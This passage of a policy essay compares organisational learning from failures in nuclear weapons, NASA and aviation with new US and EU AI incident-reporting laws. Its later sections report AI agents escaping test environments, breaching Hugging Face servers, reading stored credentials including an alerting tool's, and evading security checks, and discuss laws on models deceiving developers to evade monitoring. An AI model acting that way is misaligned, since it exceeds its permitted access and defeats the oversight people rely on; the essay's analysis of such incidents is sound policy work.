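Perrow also thought that good management could not fully solve the problem, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and strict drills. The Berkeley researchers replied that aircraft carrier crews manage both by following the hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when the pace rises.

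Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured high reliability theory. The armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to prevent accidents, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. If Perrow's ideas held up in this case, they would deserve more confidence.

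Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. A faulty alarm system at Volk Field in Wisconsin then signalled that war had begun, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

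In 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Part of its mission was to prevent false alarms by watching a radar station there, so that commanders could tell an attack on the station from a broken communications link. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both, as they would in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

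Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. La Porte objected that his group had described how a few organisations worked and had never claimed that good organisation could prevent every accident. Counting incidents is unlikely to settle the dispute, because one side can point to the close calls and the other can reply that none became a nuclear explosion. The organisations Sagan studied had an overwhelming interest in learning from these close calls, but he found that secrecy and the fear of blame kept people from reporting incidents fully, and that some officers took a close call as proof that the safeguards worked.

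### Learning by planned experiment

Adaptive management is a way to learn without waiting for a failure. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out the approach in a 1978 book, and the fisheries scientist Carl Walters developed it further. Suppose a manager doesn't know whether a fish stock is shrinking because of fishing or warming water. She writes down what each explanation predicts, cuts the catch in some areas but not in others, and monitors both. On a date fixed in advance, she compares the results with the predictions and revises the policy.

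People have recommended adaptive management much more often than they have practised it. In 2007 Walters reviewed about 100 attempts and reported that most had failed, meaning that nobody carried out the planned experiment. He blamed the cost of monitoring, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of running a complicated programme. In 2013 Martin Westgate and two co-authors searched the research on ecosystems and found 1,336 articles on adaptive management, of which only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data.

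AI companies have some advantages over fisheries, since they can collect data easily and compare two versions of a product within days. But a company is no more likely than a fisheries department to admit uncertainty willingly, especially when revising a decision on the planned date would mean withdrawing a profitable product. An experiment also measures only what its designers chose to measure, so monitoring how often each hospital orders the wrong drug would not have revealed the antibiotic shortage.

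### Rockets, airlines and liver transplants

To measure whether organisations learn from failure, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 attempts to launch rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of their study in strategy+business, organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Using a statistical model, Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. They also found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures.

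Haunschild and Sullivan asked which kinds of failure teach the most. They examined 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error. The researchers then measured how varied the causes were, using

H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four causes in four different categories scores 1.39.

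Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in that variety was associated with about 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. Repeated failures of one type did not generally make that type less common, except for accidents with a single cause.

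Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied failures force an airline to look for deeper causes instead of blaming the pilot, as the airline with two accidents did. They admit that pilots themselves might be learning more from varied failures. The benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from the industry's experience, so a company with complicated operations may gain less from varied failures of its own.

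Bennett and Snyder give a reason to distrust much of this research. They generated 1,000 imaginary operations, each with a 1% chance of failure whatever had happened before, so there was no learning to find. They then applied a common method, which estimates

chance of failure = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures)

and treats a negative c as a sign of learning from failure. When they repeated this on many sets of random data, the method usually found significant learning.

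This false result arises because the number of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the number of successes rises. Each run of successes ends in a failure, so failure always comes when the count of successes is highest for that run. The method therefore estimates a positive b, and a negative c to bring the estimated risk back down after each failure, even though nobody has learned anything. A further statistical problem makes the false result look more certain than it should.

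Bennett and Snyder list both the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar methods, though they do not claim to have refuted either. The problem is probably less serious for the airline study, which counted only failures from the previous three years. This is close to Bennett and Snyder's recommended remedy of looking only at recent events.

They tried their remedy on 111,719 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. When one patient died within a day of the operation, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was 0.74 percentage points higher, against a usual risk of about 1%. If the hospital had learned from the death, the risk should have fallen. The estimate is imprecise, and deaths further back among the previous ten transplants made no clear difference. But hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so the test covers roughly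 three months. It could not detect learning at a hospital that spent six months investigating a death before changing its practice.

The committee that gave Bennett and Snyder's paper a prize in 2026 judged that case studies are more informative than large samples here, unless researchers correct the flaw (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Case studies also show how an organisation can investigate a warning and still learn the wrong thing from it.

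### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed to seal it in the cold. Engineers had first found an O-ring damaged by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle had come home safely. The engineers worked out how much damage the seals could survive, accepted anything below that, and came to expect damage as more flights returned with it.

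Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and that each decision had seemed reasonable in light of the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In Argyris and Schön's terms, NASA revised an assumption, but it did so by lowering its standard to fit the damage.

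On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. They could not prove that the seals would fail, and their managers withdrew the advice. In practice, the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly another shuttle for more than two and a half years. The new joint worked, but the change in how NASA treated warnings did not last. On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, and again all seven people on board died. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as routine repair work.

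Foam had also come off during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis a few months before Columbia's launch, and the Atlantis mission ended safely. *Making the Most of Failure* contrasts NASA's minimal investigation of that event with the inquiry after the loss of Columbia, which reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and made 29 recommendations. NASA managers had asked for an explanation of the Atlantis foam loss but let the deadline be moved to after Columbia's launch. The inquiry concluded that NASA had never properly corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger disaster.

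*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* suggests that such lessons fade because a firm that focuses on safety after a serious error neglects other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. As time passes, the firm can return to those aims and slip back towards its old habits.

### Conditions for learning

Organisations learn best when failures are visible. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes rocket launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal", which makes them a good subject for research. An AI system that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people might do more harm than an exploding rocket without anyone noticing the failure.

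Failures also need to be frequent enough to reveal patterns and show whether corrections work. The number of failures matters as well as the rate. Between 1986 and 1996, very few flights on the nine largest American airlines went wrong, but together the airlines still averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that airlines have less to learn from as they get better at preventing accidents and serious incidents, and recommends studying ordinary flights as well.

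People can learn from a failure only if they survive it. After the Challenger disaster, NASA could ground the shuttles, spend more than two years on repairs and fly again. Frequent near misses can provide lessons with less harm, but only if people recognise them as warnings, which both the airlines and NASA often failed to do.

Finally, a failure has to be informative about the next system. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, say that the quantitative evidence for learning comes from settings where causes are fairly clear and failure rates are low. They think it remains unclear when organisations learn from experiments that fail often and for obscure reasons. Frontier AI development looks more like the second setting, and its products change quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that changes in a model,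 the software around it or its users' behaviour can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A lesson about one trick for getting round a model's safeguards can become outdated just as fast, but a lesson about the company, such as that its engineers skip checks before a deadline, is more likely to apply to the next model.

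## Why does incident reporting work in aviation?

Airlines meet most of these conditions. They cannot hide a crash, many crews fly the same type of aircraft, and the industry survives each accident. Yet in 1974 American airlines still had no reliable way to learn from each other's close calls.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. When the Boeing 727 was 44 miles from Dulles, a controller cleared it for the approach. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, the altitude printed on the side view of his chart. The overhead view on the same chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. He noticed the higher figure, discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles,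 and all 92 people on board died.

The pilots assumed that a controller with radar would give them a height limit if they needed one, while the controllers assumed that a crew navigating for itself would keep clear of the ground.

Another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). That crew missed the mountain and landed. Afterwards they looked at the chart again, realised how low they had been, and told their airline through an anonymous reporting scheme it had started in January. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United.

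United contacted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, at the Dulles tower. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly. United therefore saw no need to recommend changes to the FAA and sent a reminder only to its own crews. This was a weak test because a pilot studying a chart on the ground is more likely to read it correctly than a crew descending through turbulence.

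One airline's failure to pass information to another was partly to blame, as the usual account says. TWA's pilots did not know that the misunderstanding had nearly killed a crew at Dulles. But TWA already knew about the general problem, and the FAA had been hearing about it for seven years. The US Air Force had raised a similar question in 1967. In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers had to agree on what a clearance allowed, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice the following June.

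### Why pilots report to NASA

Witnesses told the accident investigators that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 but recognised that its power to suspend pilots' licences would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. It therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began operating in April 1976.

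The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA removes identities from incident reports. Reporters write their name and contact details on a strip attached to the form. NASA's analysts can use the strip to ask for more information, then they stamp it with the time and return it, without keeping a copy, as proof of filing. They also delete anything in the report that could identify the people involved.

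That proof is valuable because of a limited protection from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, it may still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if

- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
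- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA gives up little here. It loses some penalties for honest mistakes, many of which it would never have heard about. The exclusions leave it free to punish recklessness, much as Reason's just culture requires. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. (Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.)

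By its fiftieth anniversary, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 hazard alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. The remaining reports are still used in research, a public database and a monthly newsletter for pilots. NASA says ASRS also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight.

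Incident reports can teach only so much. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify them. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport may mean that it has become more dangerous or only that pilots there have become more willing to report. NASA also admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

### Investigations and compulsory changes

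Professional investigators examine aviation accidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international civil aviation, requires each country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. According to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a preliminary report is due within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months. If the investigators need longer, they must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation* says this statement should describe their progress and any safety issues they have raised.

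Aviation accident investigations aim only to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability (Uniting Aviation, *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*). The country where the aircraft was built may take part, and a country whose citizens died may send an expert. AI has no comparable system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the AI Incident Database was modelled on aviation but has to rely mainly on news reports.

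Independence lets investigators criticise the regulator. After Flight 514, the NTSB named the FAA's slowness to clear up the confusion as a contributing cause and made 14 recommendations. The NTSB could not order anyone to follow them, but the FAA could, and it required controllers to state height limits and airlines to install a ground proximity warning system, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. The system uses a radio altimeter to measure how fast the ground is getting closer and sounds a warning when the rate is too high.

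This equipment guards against more than the misunderstanding at Dulles. It warns the crew that they are too low, whether the cause is a bad chart, a wrong altimeter setting or a mistake that nobody has thought of. A limit on the size of the hospital agent's orders has the same advantage. The FAA credits the original system and its successor, which adds satellite positioning and a map of the terrain, with helping to reduce crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million. In early 2009, Flight Safety Foundation (2009) could still report that no aircraft with a working version of the successor had ever crashed into terrain.

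When a particular type of aircraft has a defect, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect a part, replace it or change a procedure by a set date. Nobody may fly the aircraft without complying, so airlines have to act on the lesson even if they disagree with it.

Airlines also look for trouble in flights that ended normally. In flight data programmes, they search recordings from their aircraft for events such as a steep descent close to the runway. This finds problems that the crew did not notice or chose not to report. In *Smart Skies*, the American airlines' trade association (ATA) told the Senate that voluntary programmes for sharing reports and observing crews had revealed the precursors of accidents, though it had an interest in keeping such programmes voluntary.

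### The 83% fall in fatality risk

In 1997 two national commissions called for an 80% cut in the American accident rate by 2007. Through their joint Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), the FAA and the industry began choosing safety measures for airlines to adopt voluntarily. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

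The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) measures fatality risk in "full planeload equivalents". A crash that kills everyone on board counts as one, and a crash that kills half of them counts as 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives a passenger's average risk of dying on a flight. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents on US airlines that add up to 13.9 planeloads. That is about six per decade, so a single crash that kills everyone on board can change a ten-year figure by about a sixth.

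CAST's work accounts for only part of the 83%. The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and NHTSA (2016), the American road safety regulator, repeats the qualification. Terrain warning equipment must account for part of it. There is no way to work out how much is due to incident reporting, because no comparable group of American airlines flew the same aircraft without CAST. The figure also does not show that the industry met its original goal. GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, recorded that goal as fewer fatal accidents per flight hour, which is a different measure.

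The improvement lasted, whatever caused it. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) reports that from 2016 to 2020, American carriers had less than one death a year for every 100 million people on board, against official targets of about six.

The 83% figure is good evidence that an industry can get rid of hazards it has met many times if it combines reporting with better equipment and rules, but it is weaker evidence about novel hazards. The FAA lists crashes into terrain, weather, wind shear and unfinished checklists as the causes the industry had nearly eliminated, and all of them had killed people for decades. GAO's *Aviation Safety* observed in 2000 that the work up to then had concentrated on the causes of past accidents and incidents.

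### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a published route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's recommended maximum height over the riverbank would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

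The FAA had ample warning. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that since January 2018 an aeroplane had come within 1,000 feet of a helicopter on that route or a connecting one 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times (Homendy, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). "The data was in their own systems," she told reporters (Michigan Public, *NTSB blames deep systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington D.C*, 2026). The FAA was also supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce any record of having done so for Washington.

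The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that controllers had warned of the danger of a collision and the FAA had not acted on their recommendations. The army had no flight data programme for helicopters near major airports, so its safety staff did not know that crews routinely flew above the permitted height. The board heard that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the facility look bad, according to *NTSB*, the Washington Examiner's account of the hearing.

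The control tower also had too many nuisance alarms. Its collision alarm, which sounds when two aircraft seem likely to collide, was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Homendy cites research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alarms are nuisances. The alarm sounded again about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. They said they could, and he left them to avoid it.

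ASRS was almost 49 years old by then. It had given frightened pilots a way to get their accounts to other airlines, which United's crew had lacked in 1974. But NASA can only alert the FAA to a hazard and cannot change a helicopter route itself, so ASRS had not solved the problem TWA met in 1970, when it told the regulator about a hazard and the regulator did too little.

### Certification comes first

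Pilots report incidents in aircraft that have already passed a demanding assessment. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. To get it certified, the manufacturer must show that any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

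The number comes from a simple piece of arithmetic. When regulators set the target, the record showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft might have 100 different failures capable of causing a catastrophe. Sharing the risk equally among them gives

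(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

per flight hour for each failure. No manufacturer can fly test aircraft long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and provide backups. They must also show that no single failure would be catastrophic.

The figure of 100 was a convenient guess, and the calculation covers only failures that someone has listed. But certification still removes many failures before an aircraft carries passengers, and the remaining ones are rare enough that investigators can spend a year on a single crash. No regulator holds frontier AI models to a comparable standard, so lawmakers who copy aviation's reporting system for AI copy only part of what makes flying safe.

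### Designs that change slowly

The sociologist John Downer doubts that calculations and tests can show an airliner to be extremely reliable. Airliners are nonetheless extremely reliable, and in *Rational Accidents* (2024) he argues that this is because manufacturers have changed their designs slowly. Most jet airliners since the 1950s have had the same basic layout, and companies have been cautious about new materials and new kinds of control. Engineers could therefore apply the lessons of earlier models, including those learned from fatal accidents, to each new one.

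One of Downer's main examples is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737. In 1988 a large section of its cabin roof tore off in flight, and a flight attendant died. Engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to open a small flap and let the pressure out safely. Instead, tiny cracks beside many rivets joined up. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a reasonable belief about the technology turns out to be wrong. Applying the existing theory more carefully would not have prevented it.

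Epistemic accidents are the closest thing in aviation to the novel hazards that worry AI researchers, and Downer's account of them is fairly encouraging. Perrow's normal accidents come from chance combinations of failures that may never recur, so each one teaches little. An epistemic accident exposes a false belief, and correcting that belief protects every aircraft whose designers relied on it. After the Aloha accident, for example, airlines inspected other ageing jets for the same kind of cracking. But this works only while new aircraft resemble older ones. If manufacturers had replaced the aluminium fuselage with a new design every eighteen months, the lesson about rivets would have been of little use.

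Other things also changed, including pilot training, engines and air traffic control, so it is hard to isolate the effect of slow design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, although the model should have benefited from everything described so far. It was an update of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, had passed certification, and entered a system with decades of practice in learning from accidents.

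The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing wanted to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without new simulator training, so it had a reason to treat MCAS as a small addition. Boeing's wish to keep the design familiar helped to hide the new software from pilots, whose manual did not explain it.

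Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, but they underestimated the danger. They rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. That rating allowed the software to act on a single sensor. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing also extended MCAS to flight at low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, without properly revising the assessment.

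There was also a near miss on 28 October 2018, when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by switching off the motor that moves the tail. In the maintenance log, they didn't mention switching off the motor or the stall warning that had shaken the control column for most of the flight. Mechanics worked on the symptoms in the log, and another crew flew the same aircraft the next morning. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

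Investigators suspected the sensor within days, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots how to switch off the motor. In early December, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the change.

The decision is easier to defend than that number makes it look, because the 15 predicted crashes were spread over 30 years of flying by a fleet that the analysts expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. That is one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service during the little over four months between the two crashes, which adds up to less than 150 aircraft-years. On these rough assumptions, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1.5%.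 The FAA could have thought this risk tolerable for a few months, particularly since pilots now had the directive.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had switched off the motor, as the directive advised, but could not turn the tail back by hand at the speed they were flying. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The 1.5% estimate was probably much too low, though events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The directive relied on pilots to diagnose the fault under pressure, as the original safety assessment had.

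China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, with new software and simulator training for pilots. MCAS now compares two sensors and stops working if they disagree. It can push the nose down only once each time it activates, and never too far for the pilot to pull it back up.

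## Can the new AI incident reporting laws do the same?

Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. In the European Union's AI Act, Article 55 requires incident reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 requires them from providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

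The state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the current text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* began as SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as versions of the same template.

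Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, wanted to copy California, which gives companies 15 days to report an incident and requires a report only once one has definitely happened. Legislators held out for 72 hours and a requirement to report once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The amended text became law in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

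In Europe, developers can show they comply with Article 55 by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has more precise terms. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, Article 55 and the Code | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident involving a high-risk system |
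| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | EU AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
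| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | Same | Same | No separate report, but the Code asks for related near-miss data | Not covered |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | The Act's confidentiality rules apply | The Act's confidentiality rules apply |
| Duty to analyse the cause | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules | None in the reporting rules | Root cause analysis under the Code | Provider must investigate |
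| Official summary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None specified | None specified |

California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same maximum for a first violation but allow up to $3 million for later ones (BillTrack50 gives the New York figures). In California and Illinois, the penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still report, but they face no penalty under these two acts if they don't. Even for a company just over the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

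### What counts as an incident

The three states define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury; or
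- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a model's potential to contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

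Like a list of hazards in a safety case, this definition leaves out whatever nobody foresaw. Lawmakers had thought of weapons, crimes and escapes, so companies must report only disasters that happen in those ways. If a hundred patients had died because the forty hospitals' purchasing agents bought up the antibiotic, the state laws would not have required a report. The agents made no weapon, committed no crime and did what the hospitals had asked, with a pharmacist approving each order.

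The EU defines serious incidents by the harm they cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the definition covers cases in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The deaths from the antibiotic shortage could qualify even though nobody had foreseen how they would happen. The European definition is therefore better suited to novel hazards, although somebody would first have to connect the deaths with the agents.

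Even then, it is unclear how to count the event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If one model causes harm through forty separate deployments, a regulator could record one incident or forty. A national drug shortage would look trivial if it were recorded as forty reports of slightly large orders instead of one incident.

The European definition has its own drawback because it covers incidents only after they cause harm. Under the American laws, a company may have to report a model's deception before anyone is hurt. New York's legislature had earlier considered a version tied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of damage, but the final act adopted California's definition.

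### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. California's was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, but the result would be the same under the other two.

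Most of the definition clearly does not fit the breach. Nobody appears to have been hurt, which rules out the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control, and nothing about the breach suggests a billion dollars of damage.

That leaves deception. Inside OpenAI, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including the credentials for the tool that had raised an alert about the agents. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. This looks like subverting a developer's controls, but a lawyer could argue that breaking through a control is different from deceiving the people who run it. The lawyer could also argue that the agents were taking part in an evaluation. That argument is weaker, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and a test of hacking ability may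 not be one.

The company must then judge whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The acts do not define "materially", so although a cautious company would probably have reported the breach, a reluctant one could have found a defensible reason not to.

The European rules fit the event better but may not apply to the model. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and expressly includes cyberattacks. But, as The Next Web points out, the duties under Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says the primary driver of the intrusion was an unreleased internal research model. "Primary" suggests that other models may have taken part, and the duties could apply to any already on the market.

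The European position is also not fully settled. One of the AI Act's recitals, which help courts interpret its rules, excuses some models used only for internal processes but says that models with systemic risk should always meet the relevant obligations. The AI Office could use that passage to argue that Article 55 applies to powerful internal models too.

The European rules may not cover the model, but the state laws do. Their definition of a frontier model depends on how much computing power was used to train it, and the report has to state whether the incident involved internal use. However, the state laws may not cover the event itself, which the European rules do.

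The earlier warnings are a harder test for these laws. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and on 27 June on-call staff decided that a second alert did not justify stopping the evaluation. In aviation, these would have been near misses worth telling other companies about. Anthropic could also have used a warning. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had got out of test environments and into three outside organisations. Yet no law required OpenAI to file an incident report on the May escape unless it judged that the escape involved deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

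California has one other way to learn of such events. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An assessment written after the May escape might have included it. But developers only have to summarise their assessments, so the state would not learn this way of an event that no assessor thought worth including.

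In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get round a company's internal security. In 2024, OpenAI had opposed a different bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Engadget mistook that bill for the current law when it called OpenAI's request a "surprising 180".

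The proposed monitoring would have covered both the breach and the escape that preceded it. But in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI proposed monitoring and did not mention reporting. If California adopted the monitoring proposal without changing the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an escape and not report it. OpenAI also wrote the proposal with its own conduct in mind and described the July breach closely, but the next unforeseen incident may not involve hacking.

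### What a report contains

In a state incident report, a developer has to give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and provide "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The official forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to. New York's shorter deadline of three days will get reports to the government sooner, but they will probably contain less, since a company rarely understands a complicated failure that quickly.

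Investigators need much more information to find out why an AI agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what they need and divides the possible causes into system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools the agent can use; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or makes a bad decision.

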